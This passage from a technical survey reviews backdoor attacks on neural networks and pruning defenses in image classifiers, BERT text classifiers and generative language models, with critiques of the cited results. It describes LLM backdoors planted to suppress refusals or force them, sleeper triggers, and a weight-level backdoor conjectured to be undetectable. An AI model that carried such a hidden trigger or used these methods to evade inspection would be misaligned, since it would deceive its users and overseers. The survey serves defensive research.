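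The spiking attack reduces accuracy much more, but most of the loss probably comes from training on altered recordings, and little of it from the backdoor sharing neurons with the normal task. In the DVS-Gesture transformer, accuracy fell from 93% to 70% with the burst trigger. Riaño and colleagues also tried shifting every event by a fixed amount of time. This gave an ASR of only 3%, yet accuracy fell to 68%. On CIFAR10-DVS, the shift again lowered accuracy about as much as the triggers that worked.

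The main drawback of most of these attacks is the access they require. LIRA, Marksman and Grond all need control over training, so an attacker who can only add images to a dataset can't use them as designed.

### A backdoor along a direction the network already uses

An attacker can also start with a trained network and strengthen something it has already learned. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) do this in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* and conjecture that no practical test can detect the change in the weights.

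Their work builds on a 2022 proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues for a very simple network, with one hidden layer and random weights. The incoming weights of each hidden neuron normally come from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction. The attacker draws them from a distribution with extra variance in one secret direction:

$$\mathcal{N}(0, I) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \mathcal{N}(0, I + \theta\,\nu\nu^{\top})$$

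Here $\nu$ is the secret direction, which has only a few nonzero entries, and $\theta$ is the amount of extra variance. Adding a multiple of $\nu$ to an input activates the backdoor. Finding such a direction is a sparse principal component analysis problem, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve for suitable settings. If they are right, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of network apart, even with full access to the weights.

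Eggen and colleagues choose a direction that matters to the network instead of a random one. They find the direction that best separates one class from another in a late layer, keep only its largest entries, and increase the variance of the layer's weights along it. For example, if the weights have a variance of 0.01 and $\theta$ is 0.1, the variance along the direction rises to 0.11, which makes typical values about 3.3 times as large. They then optimize a faint trigger that pushes images of the source class along this direction. Removing the direction should reduce accuracy on clean images, because the network uses it to tell the two classes apart.

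The 2022 proof does not cover this construction, because trained weights do not follow a known Gaussian distribution and the direction is no longer random. In the conjecture, a defender has one network and must decide whether its weights come from ordinary training alone or from ordinary training plus the extra variance. The defender is allowed to know $\theta$ and to estimate the direction. Eggen and colleagues argue that the test would still fail because ordinary training also creates directions with high variance, so an unusual one could be a learned feature.

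The conjecture also assumes that the defender has no clean version of the network and can't train one. This is reasonable for someone who outsourced the training, but not for a defender with enough data and computing power to train a clean network for comparison. The conjecture covers only the change to the weights, so someone could still notice the trigger in an image.

The conjecture requires a suitably small $\theta$, but Eggen and colleagues do not know how small. In one network trained on blood-cell images, an extra variance of 0.01 gave an ASR of 24%, while 0.025 gave 88% and 0.1 gave 97%. Nobody has shown that a value can be both large enough for a reliable attack and small enough to be undetectable.

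In another 2026 preprint, Choudhary and colleagues offer a proof that backdoors in trained image classifiers can be undetectable. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored network with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights, so it doesn't show that the backdoored network resembles an ordinary trained one.

The experiments on the new attack mostly test whether a defender can remove the backdoor or reconstruct the trigger. They don't include a statistical test for separating backdoored weights from clean ones. Eggen and colleagues used ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, with 16 pairs of source and target classes. They pruned each network until accuracy had fallen by about 5 points. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for some of the pairs, along with how often the same trigger fooled a clean network.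 The averages cover all 16 pairs.

| Network and classes | Clean network | Backdoored network | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil to eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast to basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% |
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 93% |
| Transformer, basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 75% |
| Transformer, lymphocyte to monocyte | 25% | 98% | 44% |
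| Transformer, automobile to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| Average of all 16 pairs | 53% | 93% | 88% |

Pruning usually failed, but the attack success rate (ASR) after pruning overstates how much of the backdoor survived. The automobile trigger fooled a clean network 91% of the time, so the ASR would stay high even if pruning removed the backdoor completely. The two basophil pairs are much stronger evidence that pruning failed, because the trigger rarely worked on a network without the backdoor.

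Eggen and colleagues overstate their result for some pairs of network and defense when they say that no defense neutralized the attack without making the network unusable. Pruning the lymphocyte network lowered the ASR from 98% to 44% and left accuracy at 95%. In a ResNet-18 trained on tissue images, limiting the size of the largest weights lowered the ASR from 88% to 35%, close to the 27% of a clean network, and accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%.

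They also say that planting the backdoor reduces accuracy negligibly. That is fair for most of the transformers, but six of the eight ResNet-18 networks lost at least three points, and one lost nine. A user with a strict acceptance test might reject those networks.

Eggen and colleagues did not test the attack against CLP, ANP or RNP, so their pruning results don't show whether it would survive those methods. Even a proof that the backdoor is undetectable would not show that it is impossible to remove, because a defender can retrain any network without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning would erase theirs. They limited fine-tuning to five epochs because, they argue, doing it for long enough amounts to training the network again.

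## Pruning attention heads in text classifiers

Most of the methods described so far score the channels of convolutional image networks. Text classifiers are usually transformers, where a defender can also prune a larger unit, the attention head. A typical text classifier starts as a pre-trained encoder, a network that someone else trained on a large amount of text. The user downloads it, adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the whole network on labeled examples. The trigger rarely appears in the user's data, so a backdoor in the encoder can survive fine-tuning.

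### Heads, feed-forward neurons and the residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. BERT, the encoder in most of these experiments, puts a classification token at the start of every text. The output layer uses only this token's final list, so a trigger can change the prediction only by changing that list.

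The lists pass through a series of blocks. In each block, attention heads move information between tokens, and then feed-forward neurons process each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list instead of replacing it. This running total, called the residual stream, carries information forward even if a head contributes nothing.

Let $X$ contain one row of numbers for each token. Leaving out biases and normalization, a block with $H$ heads computes

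$$A_h = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_h K_h^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad X' = X + \sum_{h=1}^{H} m_h\, A_h X W_h^V W_h^O, \qquad X'' = X' + \phi(X'W_1)\,W_2$$

Here the queries $Q_h$ and keys $K_h$ are linear transformations of $X$, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Row $i$ of $A_h$ contains the attention weights of token $i$, which add up to 1 and determine how much information the token receives from every other token. $W_h^V$ and $W_h^O$ determine what the head copies and where it adds the result. The last formula describes the feed-forward neurons, with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and a nonlinear function $\phi$. The number $m_h$ is the head's mask, so setting it to 0 prunes the head.

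### Why the channel scores don't carry over

Average activity is a poor score for an attention head because the head's attention weights always add up to 1, so their average is the same whether the head focuses on one token or spreads its attention evenly. The feed-forward neurons in BERT are more like convolutional channels, but their activation function can output negative numbers, which makes average activity less reliable for them too.

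Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) relies on each filter applying the same weights to every input. An attention head's attention weights depend on the text, so the size of its stored weights doesn't determine how strongly it reacts to a trigger. CLP's outlier rule would also be too restrictive, because at the usual threshold it could prune at most one of the 12 heads in each of standard BERT's 12 blocks. Scores based on stored batch-normalization statistics don't apply either, because BERT normalizes each token separately and stores no averages from training.

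A defender could still learn a mask for each head, as adversarial neuron pruning does for channels. But the model has only 144 heads, with about 200,000 weights each, so removing one is a much coarser change than removing a channel.

### Fine-pruning a backdoored encoder

In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) built a backdoor that doesn't depend on the user's task. They trained a copy of BERT to give the classification token a fixed list of numbers whenever the text contained the trigger. They also trained the copy to match the original BERT on clean text, so that it would remain useful. After the user fine-tunes the copy, the output layer assigns some label to the fixed list, and texts with the trigger tend to receive that label. The attacker can't know in advance which label it will be, so they plant several triggers, each with a different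 list.

Fine-pruning failed to remove this backdoor. Shen and colleagues attribute the attack's success mainly to changes in the attention scores. This may help explain the failure, because pruning inactive neurons doesn't directly change which tokens the heads attend to.

### Attention drift

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) includes work, first published in 2022, on how attention changes in backdoored classifiers. Many heads behave normally on clean text but shift their attention to the trigger when it appears. In one example, the tokens of a positive film review attend mostly to "brilliant". After the attacker adds the trigger word "entirely", they attend mostly to that word, and the classifier labels the review negative.

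To count such heads, Lyu first looks for focus heads, in which a large share of tokens have their highest attention weight on the same token. Lyu groups these heads by what they focus on in clean text. Semantic heads focus on strongly positive or negative words, separator heads on punctuation or special markers, and non-semantic heads on anything else. A head drifts if its focus shifts to the trigger.

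Among models trained on IMDB film reviews, 86% of the backdoored ones had at least one drifting separator head, compared with 1% of the clean ones. The drifting heads were mostly in the last three layers.

Lyu then pruned the drifting heads to find out whether they caused the wrong answers. The table gives the results for IMDB.

| Type of head pruned | Average number of drifting heads | Gain in accuracy on triggered reviews |
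|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 4.9 | 2.17 points |
| Separator | 13.9 | 22.29 points |
| Non-semantic | 7.0 | 6.04 points |
| All three | 25.9 | 30.81 points |

Lyu expected semantic heads to matter most in sentiment classification, and suggests that separator heads had a larger effect because there were more of them. But the gain per head was also larger for separator heads (about 1.6 points, versus 0.4 for semantic heads), so their number is probably not the whole explanation.

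The drifting heads contribute to the backdoor, but pruning them left most of it intact. The backdoored IMDB models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 97%, so they classified about 3% of triggered reviews correctly. The 31-point gain from pruning brings that to roughly 34%. Lyu also zeroed the part of the residual stream that is added to each pruned head's output. This removes more information than the mask $m_h$ does, so the heads alone may not account for the whole gain.

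Lyu warns that this pruning is a way to study the heads, not a defense. It requires the real trigger, because a head's drift is visible only when the trigger is present.

### PURE

Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, propose PURE, a method that looks for the affected heads using only clean text. They started with a BERT model that had a backdoor triggered by rare strings such as "bb". In five of the 12 heads in the last layer, "bb" received more than 90% of the classification token's attention. On clean text, the same heads mostly spread their attention widely. Zhao and colleagues compare this behavior to that of the dormant neurons that Liu and colleagues found in image networks.

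They measure the spread by the variance of the classification token's attention weights. For a text of $n$ tokens with weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$, it is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(a_j - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2$$

The variance is 0 if every token gets the same weight and $1/n$ if one token gets all of it. With four tokens, weights of 0.25 each give 0, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.23. PURE prunes the heads with the lowest variance on clean text:

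1. Fine-tune the downloaded encoder on clean data.
2. Calculate each head's average variance on clean validation texts.
3. Prune the head with the lowest variance and measure accuracy. Repeat until accuracy falls below 85%.
4. Return to the downloaded encoder, prune the same heads, and fine-tune it with an added penalty on concentrated attention.

This ranking can miss some of the heads that Lyu identified. A separator head that attends strongly to a comma in clean text has a high variance, so PURE would keep it, even though pruning separator heads had the largest effect in Lyu's test. Zhao and colleagues found a similar head in their model, which attended to "bad" in a clean review and to "bb" in a triggered one.

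The penalty in step 4, which they call attention normalization, is meant to deal with such heads. The loss becomes

$$L + \mu \sum_{l} \lambda_l \sum_{h} \|a^{(l,h)}\|_2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss and $a^{(l,h)}$ lists the classification token's attention weights in head $h$ of layer $l$. The length of this list is smallest when attention is even. In the four-token example, it is 0.5 for equal weights and 0.97 for the concentrated ones. The number $\mu$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $\lambda_l$ makes it stronger in layers whose remaining heads have low variance.

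Zhao and colleagues tested five attacks on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts labeled positive or negative. BadNets, RIPPLe and LWP use rare strings as triggers, and LWP plants the backdoor in every layer. HiddenKiller rewrites the text to start with a subordinate clause, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible. The target label is always "positive".

When the attacker poisoned BERT using IMDB reviews instead of SST-2, PURE lowered the ASR of the three rare-string attacks from 83–98% to 10–15%. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. The next table shows the ASR when the attacker used SST-2. All the defenses include fine-tuning. The last column shows how often the trigger causes a network that never had a backdoor to misclassify text.

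| Attack | Fine-tuning only | Head pruning | Normalization | PURE (both) | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 46.5% | 14.3% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| RIPPLe | 100% | 25.7% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 8.3% |
| LWP | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| HiddenKiller | 41.7% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| StyleBkd | 35.4% | 27.4% | 34.0% | 29.5% | 17.8% |

Against BadNets and RIPPLe, normalization produced almost all of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR). Pruning alone was also unreliable. In the BadNets test with IMDB, it left an average ASR of 35%, with a standard deviation of 35 points over five runs. Defending against LWP required both steps, and the attack still succeeded 71% of the time.

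PURE removed most of the backdoor's own effect for HiddenKiller and StyleBkd, although the reduction in ASR appears small. Both attacks rewrite the review, which can change its meaning or make it harder to classify, so even a clean encoder labels some negative reviews positive. After PURE, the clean encoder's ASR was 30.3% for HiddenKiller's syntactic trigger and 23.2% for StyleBkd's stylistic one. The backdoored encoders' ASRs were only about 4 and 6 points higher, compared with 16 and 18 points higher when both kinds of encoder received ordinary fine-tuning. PURE also made the clean encoder more likely to mislabel the rewritten reviews.

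### Six other ways to choose heads

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six pruning strategies on BERT with the HiddenKiller and StyleBkd triggers. They used PURE's 85% accuracy threshold.

- Gradient-based pruning removes the heads whose key weights have the smallest loss gradients on clean data.
- Gradient-based pruning with sparsification also adds penalties on the size of the weights during fine-tuning.
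- Layer-wise pruning removes the lowest-variance heads in each layer, from 20% in early layers to 80% in late ones.
- Randomized pruning removes heads at random to make several networks, which it then uses together.
- Reinforcement-learning pruning usually removes the head with the lowest precomputed score, but sometimes picks one at random.
- Bayesian pruning runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and removes the heads that vary least.

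Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR. The first three rows repeat the results of Zhao and colleagues.

| Method | HiddenKiller (syntax) | StyleBkd (style) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 91.9% / 41.7% | 92.3% / 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 91.5% / 33.4% | 91.3% / 28.2% |
| PURE | 91.6% / 34.5% | 91.7% / 29.5% |
| Gradient-based | 91.6% / 31.7% | 91.3% / 30.3% |
| Gradient-based with sparsification | 92.7% / 33.6% | 91.0% / 31.6% |
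| Layer-wise | 92.6% / 37.4% | 92.5% / 33.0% |
| Randomized | 92.4% / 37.5% | 92.6% / 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% / 35.5% | 92.8% / 28.1% |
| Bayesian | 92.6% / 37.4% | 92.6% / 29.5% |

The best strategies barely improve on fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, which requires no pruning. They lowered the attack success rate by another 1.6 points for the syntactic attack and 0.1 for the stylistic one, though reinforcement learning also kept 1.5 points more accuracy on the latter.

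Even these small differences are uncertain. Chapagain and colleagues report testing on 6,730 examples and validating on 872, while Zhao and colleagues report the reverse. If both descriptions are right, the first three rows come from a different test set.

The reinforcement-learning strategy is also less new than its name suggests, because it is close to PURE's ranking with some random choices added. The scores that guide it are fixed in advance, and Chapagain and colleagues call it variance-guided. Its ASRs of 35.5% and 28.1% are almost the same as the 35.6% and 27.4% that Zhao and colleagues got from head pruning alone.

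### Why the best strategy differed between triggers

Chapagain and colleagues don't explain why gradient-based pruning did best on the syntactic trigger, while reinforcement learning and Bayesian pruning did better on the stylistic one. Sentence structure may be only weakly related to whether a review is positive. Heads that detect an opening subordinate clause would then have small gradients on clean reviews, and gradient-based pruning would remove them early. If these heads concentrate their attention on the comma after the clause, their variance would be high, so pruning by variance would keep them.

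A biblical style depends on many word choices throughout the text. Heads that respond to word choice probably help with sentiment too, so small gradients wouldn't distinguish them from other heads. The experiments don't test either part of this explanation, and it doesn't explain why Bayesian pruning should suit stylistic triggers.

The evidence for a difference between methods is stronger on the syntactic trigger than on the stylistic one. Gradient-based pruning beat reinforcement learning by 3.8 points on the syntactic trigger, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 2.0. It did 2.2 points worse on the stylistic trigger, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.5. Bayesian pruning was less than one point better than gradient-based pruning on the stylistic trigger, which could easily be chance.

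### Aligning heads instead of removing them

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, look for heads whose attention patterns are too similar. They reason that a trigger is such a simple cue that many heads attend to the same tokens when it appears. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns with identical proportions. In a Llama 2 model with the HiddenKiller backdoor, the top 1% of head pairs had similarities of at least 0.89 on clean text and at least 0.97 on triggered text.

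They give each head $h$ a safety score:

$$S_h = 1 - \left[\alpha \max_{j \ne h} \cos(A_h, A_j) + (1-\alpha)\frac{G_h}{\max_j G_j}\right]$$

where $G_h$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the head's output. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.7$, a head with a highest similarity of 0.95 and a relative sensitivity of 0.4 scores $1 - (0.665 + 0.12) = 0.215$. Heads below 0.3 are suspicious and heads above 0.7 are safe.

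High sensitivity makes a head more suspicious here, whereas Chapagain and colleagues prune the heads with the smallest gradients. Both rules can make sense because they can use different inputs. A large gradient on clean text suggests that the normal task depends on the head, while a large gradient on triggered text can mean that the backdoor depends on it.

The defender then trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe ones. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the network on a few clean examples, with a learning rate 40 times as high for safe heads as for suspicious ones. In BERT sentiment classifiers, aligning the attention patterns without fine-tuning left an average ASR of 21% but lowered accuracy to 83%. Fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 90% and the ASR down to 17%.

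Jin and colleagues compared this with fine-pruning, PURE and maximum-entropy fine-tuning, which first trains the network to be uncertain about its labels. The averages below are calculated from their results for five attacks, with clean accuracy listed first and ASR second.

| Network and task | No defense | Fine-pruning | PURE | Maximum entropy | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 90.3% / 94.2% | 88.9% / 32.9% | 87.7% / 26.0% | 89.1% / 26.4% | 89.7% / 16.9% |
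| BERT, news topics | 89.9% / 95.7% | 88.5% / 26.7% | 88.8% / 25.2% | 89.5% / 15.7% | 89.2% / 15.2% |
| Llama 2, sentiment | 84.2% / 86.2% | 81.7% / 43.2% | 81.2% / 35.4% | 81.9% / 25.0% | 83.3% / 22.1% |
| Llama 2, news topics | 80.9% / 79.6% | 76.6% / 46.8% | 78.4% / 41.5% | 79.4% / 25.8% | 80.9% / 25.9% |

Alignment had a lower average attack success rate than either pruning method in every row, but on news topics it was at most one point better than maximum-entropy fine-tuning. Fine-pruning considerably weakened these backdoors, but not the task-independent backdoor that Shen and colleagues built.

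PURE did worse on HiddenKiller than on BadNets in all four rows. Jin and colleagues explain that a syntactic trigger doesn't draw attention to a single token, so PURE's variance score is less useful. This is plausible for BERT, but the Llama 2 results may be unfair to PURE. They kept PURE's 85% accuracy threshold for stopping, and eight of their ten Llama 2 classifiers were below 85% before any defense. Unless PURE's initial fine-tuning raised the accuracy of these eight, PURE would have stopped after pruning one head.

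PURE scores heads on clean text alone. In the deployment that Jin and colleagues describe, the defender instead monitors incoming texts and begins the repair when one makes the heads unusually similar, so the defender can't find the suspicious heads until a triggered text arrives.

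## Pruning heads and feed-forward neurons in generative language models

A text classifier chooses one of a few labels, but a generative language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a backdoor can change the model's behavior instead of causing a wrong label. When the trigger is in the prompt, the model might carry out requests it would normally refuse, refuse harmless ones, or write in an unusually negative tone. The defender can still prune attention heads or feed-forward neurons, but it is harder to tell whether the pruning worked.

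### Judging free text

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To score backdoors that suppress refusals, they used a separate language model to check whether each answer complied with the harmful request. For sentiment backdoors, they used another model to check whether the answer was strongly negative. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts whose answers meet the relevant test.

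An ASR of this kind is hard to interpret without knowing how the model behaves when the trigger is absent. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. The average ASR in Mistral-7B-Instruct was 89%, but the original model already answered 84% of the same requests without a trigger. The backdoor made much more difference in Llama-2-13B-Chat, where the ASR was 90% and the original model answered only 11% of the requests.

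Generative language models also have no single equivalent of clean accuracy. Researchers use MMLU, HumanEval and MT-Bench instead. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 0.25. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that another model grades from 1 to 10. Some researchers report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better).

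### Removing half of a model

Hughes and colleagues expected general abilities to be spread across a model and backdoors to occupy a small part of it. If so, pruning should break the backdoor first. They tried five strategies:

- removing whole attention heads;
- removing whole feed-forward layers;
- removing the smallest individual weights in the model;
- removing the smallest individual weights in each layer;
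- removing individual weights at random.

They applied each strategy to every backdoored model at sparsity levels of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%, where 50% means removing half of the units in question. The approximate averages at 50% were:

| Backdoor | What they pruned | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Heads | 21% | 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | Feed-forward layers | 21% | 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
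| Refusal suppression | Individual weights, whole model | 21% | 2% | 0.30 |
| Sentiment | Heads or feed-forward layers | 46% | 26% | 0.44 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis holds for refusal suppression, because the models kept about 75% of their original MMLU score of about 0.58 after losing half of their heads or feed-forward layers. But random guessing would yield 43% of the original score, and the models kept only 55% to 61% of the portion above that level. Pruning heads left 48% of the original ASR and pruning feed-forward layers left 33%, so the backdoor did weaken faster than general ability, though only slightly when they pruned heads. For sentiment, the models kept about 57% of the ASR and 58% of the MMLU score above guessing, which supports Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that this backdoor is at least as spread out as general ability.

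The starting ASR of 21% is also a weak basis for the claim about refusals. It averages over many models in which the backdoor hardly worked. The strongest refusal backdoor in each of the six language models had an ASR between 22% and 82%. Those six models also answered 16% of harmful requests on average without the trigger, so some of the 21% may not come from backdoors. Pruning can also lower the ASR by damaging a model so much that it can't write a useful answer. Removing individual weights probably did this, since the resulting MMLU score of 0.30 is close to chance.

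Even a clean result would be weak evidence of where a backdoor is. Suppose each model's backdoor depends on one head and the defender removes half of the heads at random. Half of the models would lose the backdoor completely and the other half would keep it, so the average ASR would fall by half. The average could fall by the same amount if each backdoor depended on many heads and weakened in every model.

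At 90% sparsity, the sentiment ASR rose to between 61% and 81% while MMLU fell to 0.24. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger as the model degrades. A simpler possibility is that the damaged models write text that the sentiment judge often marks as negative, with or without the trigger. Running the same pruned models on prompts without the trigger would show which explanation is right.

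### Pruning baselines in BackdoorLLM

Li, Huang and colleagues tested pruning on Llama-2-7B-Chat as one of several defenses. They used Wanda, a compression method that removes the weights with the lowest product of weight size and typical input size. Wanda needs some ordinary text but not the trigger. They tried it against backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests (forced refusals) or answer harmful ones (jailbreaks).

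| Attack and trigger | Forced refusal, before | After pruning | Jailbreak, before | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one word | 94.5% | 22.0% | 87.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI, a topic | 99.0% | 29.5% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Sleeper, a year | 54.9% | 3.5% | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| MTBA, several alternative words | 89.9% | 32.5% | 83.8% | 85.9% |
| CTBA, words spread over the prompt | 82.2% | 48.5% | 84.9% | 90.9% |
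| Average | 84.1% | 27.2% | 84.2% | 85.7% |

Pruning weakened the forced refusals considerably but had no effect on the jailbreaks. Perplexity rose from about 7.5 to between 11 and 12 in both cases, so the model also got worse at ordinary text. The jailbreak figures above come from the paper's main jailbreak results. Its table of defenses gives an average jailbreak ASR of 96.1% before pruning, but that column is identical to the one for sentiment classification and is almost certainly a copying mistake.

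The difference may arise because a forced refusal requires the model to do something unusual, while a jailbreak only requires it to stop refusing. Damaging the model can disrupt the unusual response, but it can also weaken the tendency to refuse that the model learned in safety training. Li, Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why fine-tuning fails against jailbreaks.

The better defenses against forced refusals did not use pruning. CROW, which fine-tunes the model to keep its internal representations consistent from layer to layer, left an average ASR of 4.7%. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, left 0.1%. Both did worse against jailbreaks, where CROW left 86% and CleanGen 42%.

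### Finding heads when the trigger is known

A researcher who has the trigger can measure how much each head contributes to the backdoor. In *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), Yu, Zhou and colleagues do this by switching off one head at a time. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes the score as the average effect that removing a head has on the output the attacker wants. A head scores highly if the model stops producing that output on triggered prompts when the head is removed.

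Removing about 3% of the heads reduced the ASR by about 90%, or by over 90% according to the conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, 3% is about 31 heads. This is far less than the half of all heads removed in ToxScreen, and it is direct evidence that a backdoor can depend on a few heads. But a defender can't calculate the score without the trigger.

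The reduction in attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how strictly one defines the attacker's output. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduces the result on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but criticizes ASR as a measure. If the backdoor makes the model say "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" and the pruned model says "We are sorry. We cannot help with that", an exact-match test counts the backdoor as gone even though the user still gets a refusal. ASR also doesn't show whether the pruned model is still useful on normal prompts.

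Pruning the heads that a backdoor uses may also affect a model's normal behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines the Gaperon models, which have 1 to 24 billion parameters and a backdoor from pretraining that switches the output language. The heads that process the trigger overlapped with those that normally determine the output language. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either group, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Two groups of 20 heads with that overlap would share about 6 to 12 heads. Pruning the shared heads could therefore interfere with the model's ordinary choice of language.

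Scores that only estimate the effect of removing a component can also identify the wrong components. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes models continue in French. It uses sparse autoencoders, which separate a layer's activity into simpler features, and estimates each feature's effect from gradients. Some features in late layers scored highly because they help the model write French, but changing them did not control the backdoor. A defender who relied on these scores could damage the model's French and leave the backdoor in place.

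*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) finds that early feed-forward layers and the initial token representations matter most for a backdoor that switches the model to toxic language. It replaces whole modules with simplified versions instead of pruning neurons. This finding could be consistent with the results for attention heads, since early layers could recognize the trigger, heads could pass that information to later tokens, and later layers could turn it into text. Breaking any one of these steps would stop the backdoor, so if removing a component stops it, that component is necessary but may not contain the whole backdoor.

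### Critical neuron isolation pruning

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, try to make pruning work as well when the defender doesn't know the trigger as when the defender does. Their method, DeCNIP, searches for a string that works like the trigger, then uses it to find feed-forward neurons to prune. The defender needs the model's weights, some harmful and harmless prompts, and a way to judge whether an answer is harmful.

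They based the search on how backdoored models behave internally. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts with the trigger looked more like harmless prompts than like the same harmful prompts without it. The search therefore looks for a string $m$ that makes the model's output on harmful prompts resemble its output on harmless ones:

$$\min_m \sum_{x,\,y} \text{CrossEntropy}\left(f(m \oplus x),\, f(y)\right)$$

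Here $x$ is a harmful prompt, $y$ is a harmless one, $f$ gives the model's output probabilities, and $m \oplus x$ is the prompt with the string in front. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with three exclamation marks. Use gradients to list replacements for each that would lower the loss.
2. Make many copies of the string, replace one random token in each, and keep the copy with the lowest loss.
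3. Test the string on the harmful prompts and save it if it works often enough. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to collect several strings.
4. Measure each feed-forward neuron's average activation on harmful prompts with the saved strings, and compare it with a baseline, the mean of its averages on harmful and harmless prompts without them.
5. Multiply the weights of neurons that changed too much by a small number, the damping factor.

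The last step weakens neurons, and removes them only if the damping factor is 0. In step 4, a neuron counts as critical if both activations are positive and the activation increases by more than $\eta$ in absolute terms and by more than $\lambda$ relative to the baseline. In two of the three weight matrices of each feed-forward layer, a neuron also counts as critical if its activation changes sign and changes by more than $\eta$.

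The comparison resembles trigger-activated change (TAC), but it is less careful and uses a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one. The next table applies the first rule to invented activations, using the Llama-2 settings, $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$.

| Neuron | Harmless | Harmful | Baseline | Harmful with string | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 7 | 9 | 8 | 9.5 | No, the rise is only 19% |
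| C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| D | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | No, the activation fell |

Neuron C responds to harmful requests in general, and the string has no effect on it. The rule selects it anyway because the baseline mixes harmful and harmless prompts. The string almost switches off neuron D, but the rule ignores decreases unless the sign changes. That could be a serious omission for this kind of backdoor, since suppressing the neurons that lead to a refusal is an obvious way to stop a model from refusing.

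### What DeCNIP removed

Li, Han and colleagues tested four jailbreak backdoors on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. BadEdit and JailbreakEdit write the backdoor directly into the weights, while VPI and SleeperAgent add it through training. The researchers used 712 harmful prompts the defender had not seen, and counted an attack as successful only if one classifier labeled the answer unsafe and another labeled it as following the instruction. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) with the attacker's original trigger. The other defenses compared are Wanda and two head-pruning methods from work on text classifiers, PURE and the gradient-based strategy of Chapagain and colleagues.

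| Model | No defense | Wanda | PURE | Gradient-based | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 37.0% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 25.6% | 14.4% | 13.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 32.5% | 30.8% | 31.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 33.0% | 0.2% |

DeCNIP changed only about 0.1% of the neurons. It also reduced the average ASR on Llama-2-70B from 57% to 7%. It did worst on Llama-2-7B, with an ASR of 16% for both VPI and JailbreakEdit. The models kept about 97% of their scores on average over MT-Bench, HumanEval and a set of everyday instructions. The largest loss was on MT-Bench, where Llama-3.1's score fell from 7.9 to 7.2. The head-pruning methods lowered scores far more. PURE reduced Llama-3.1's HumanEval score from 49% to 0.6%, and the gradient-based strategy reduced it to 12%.

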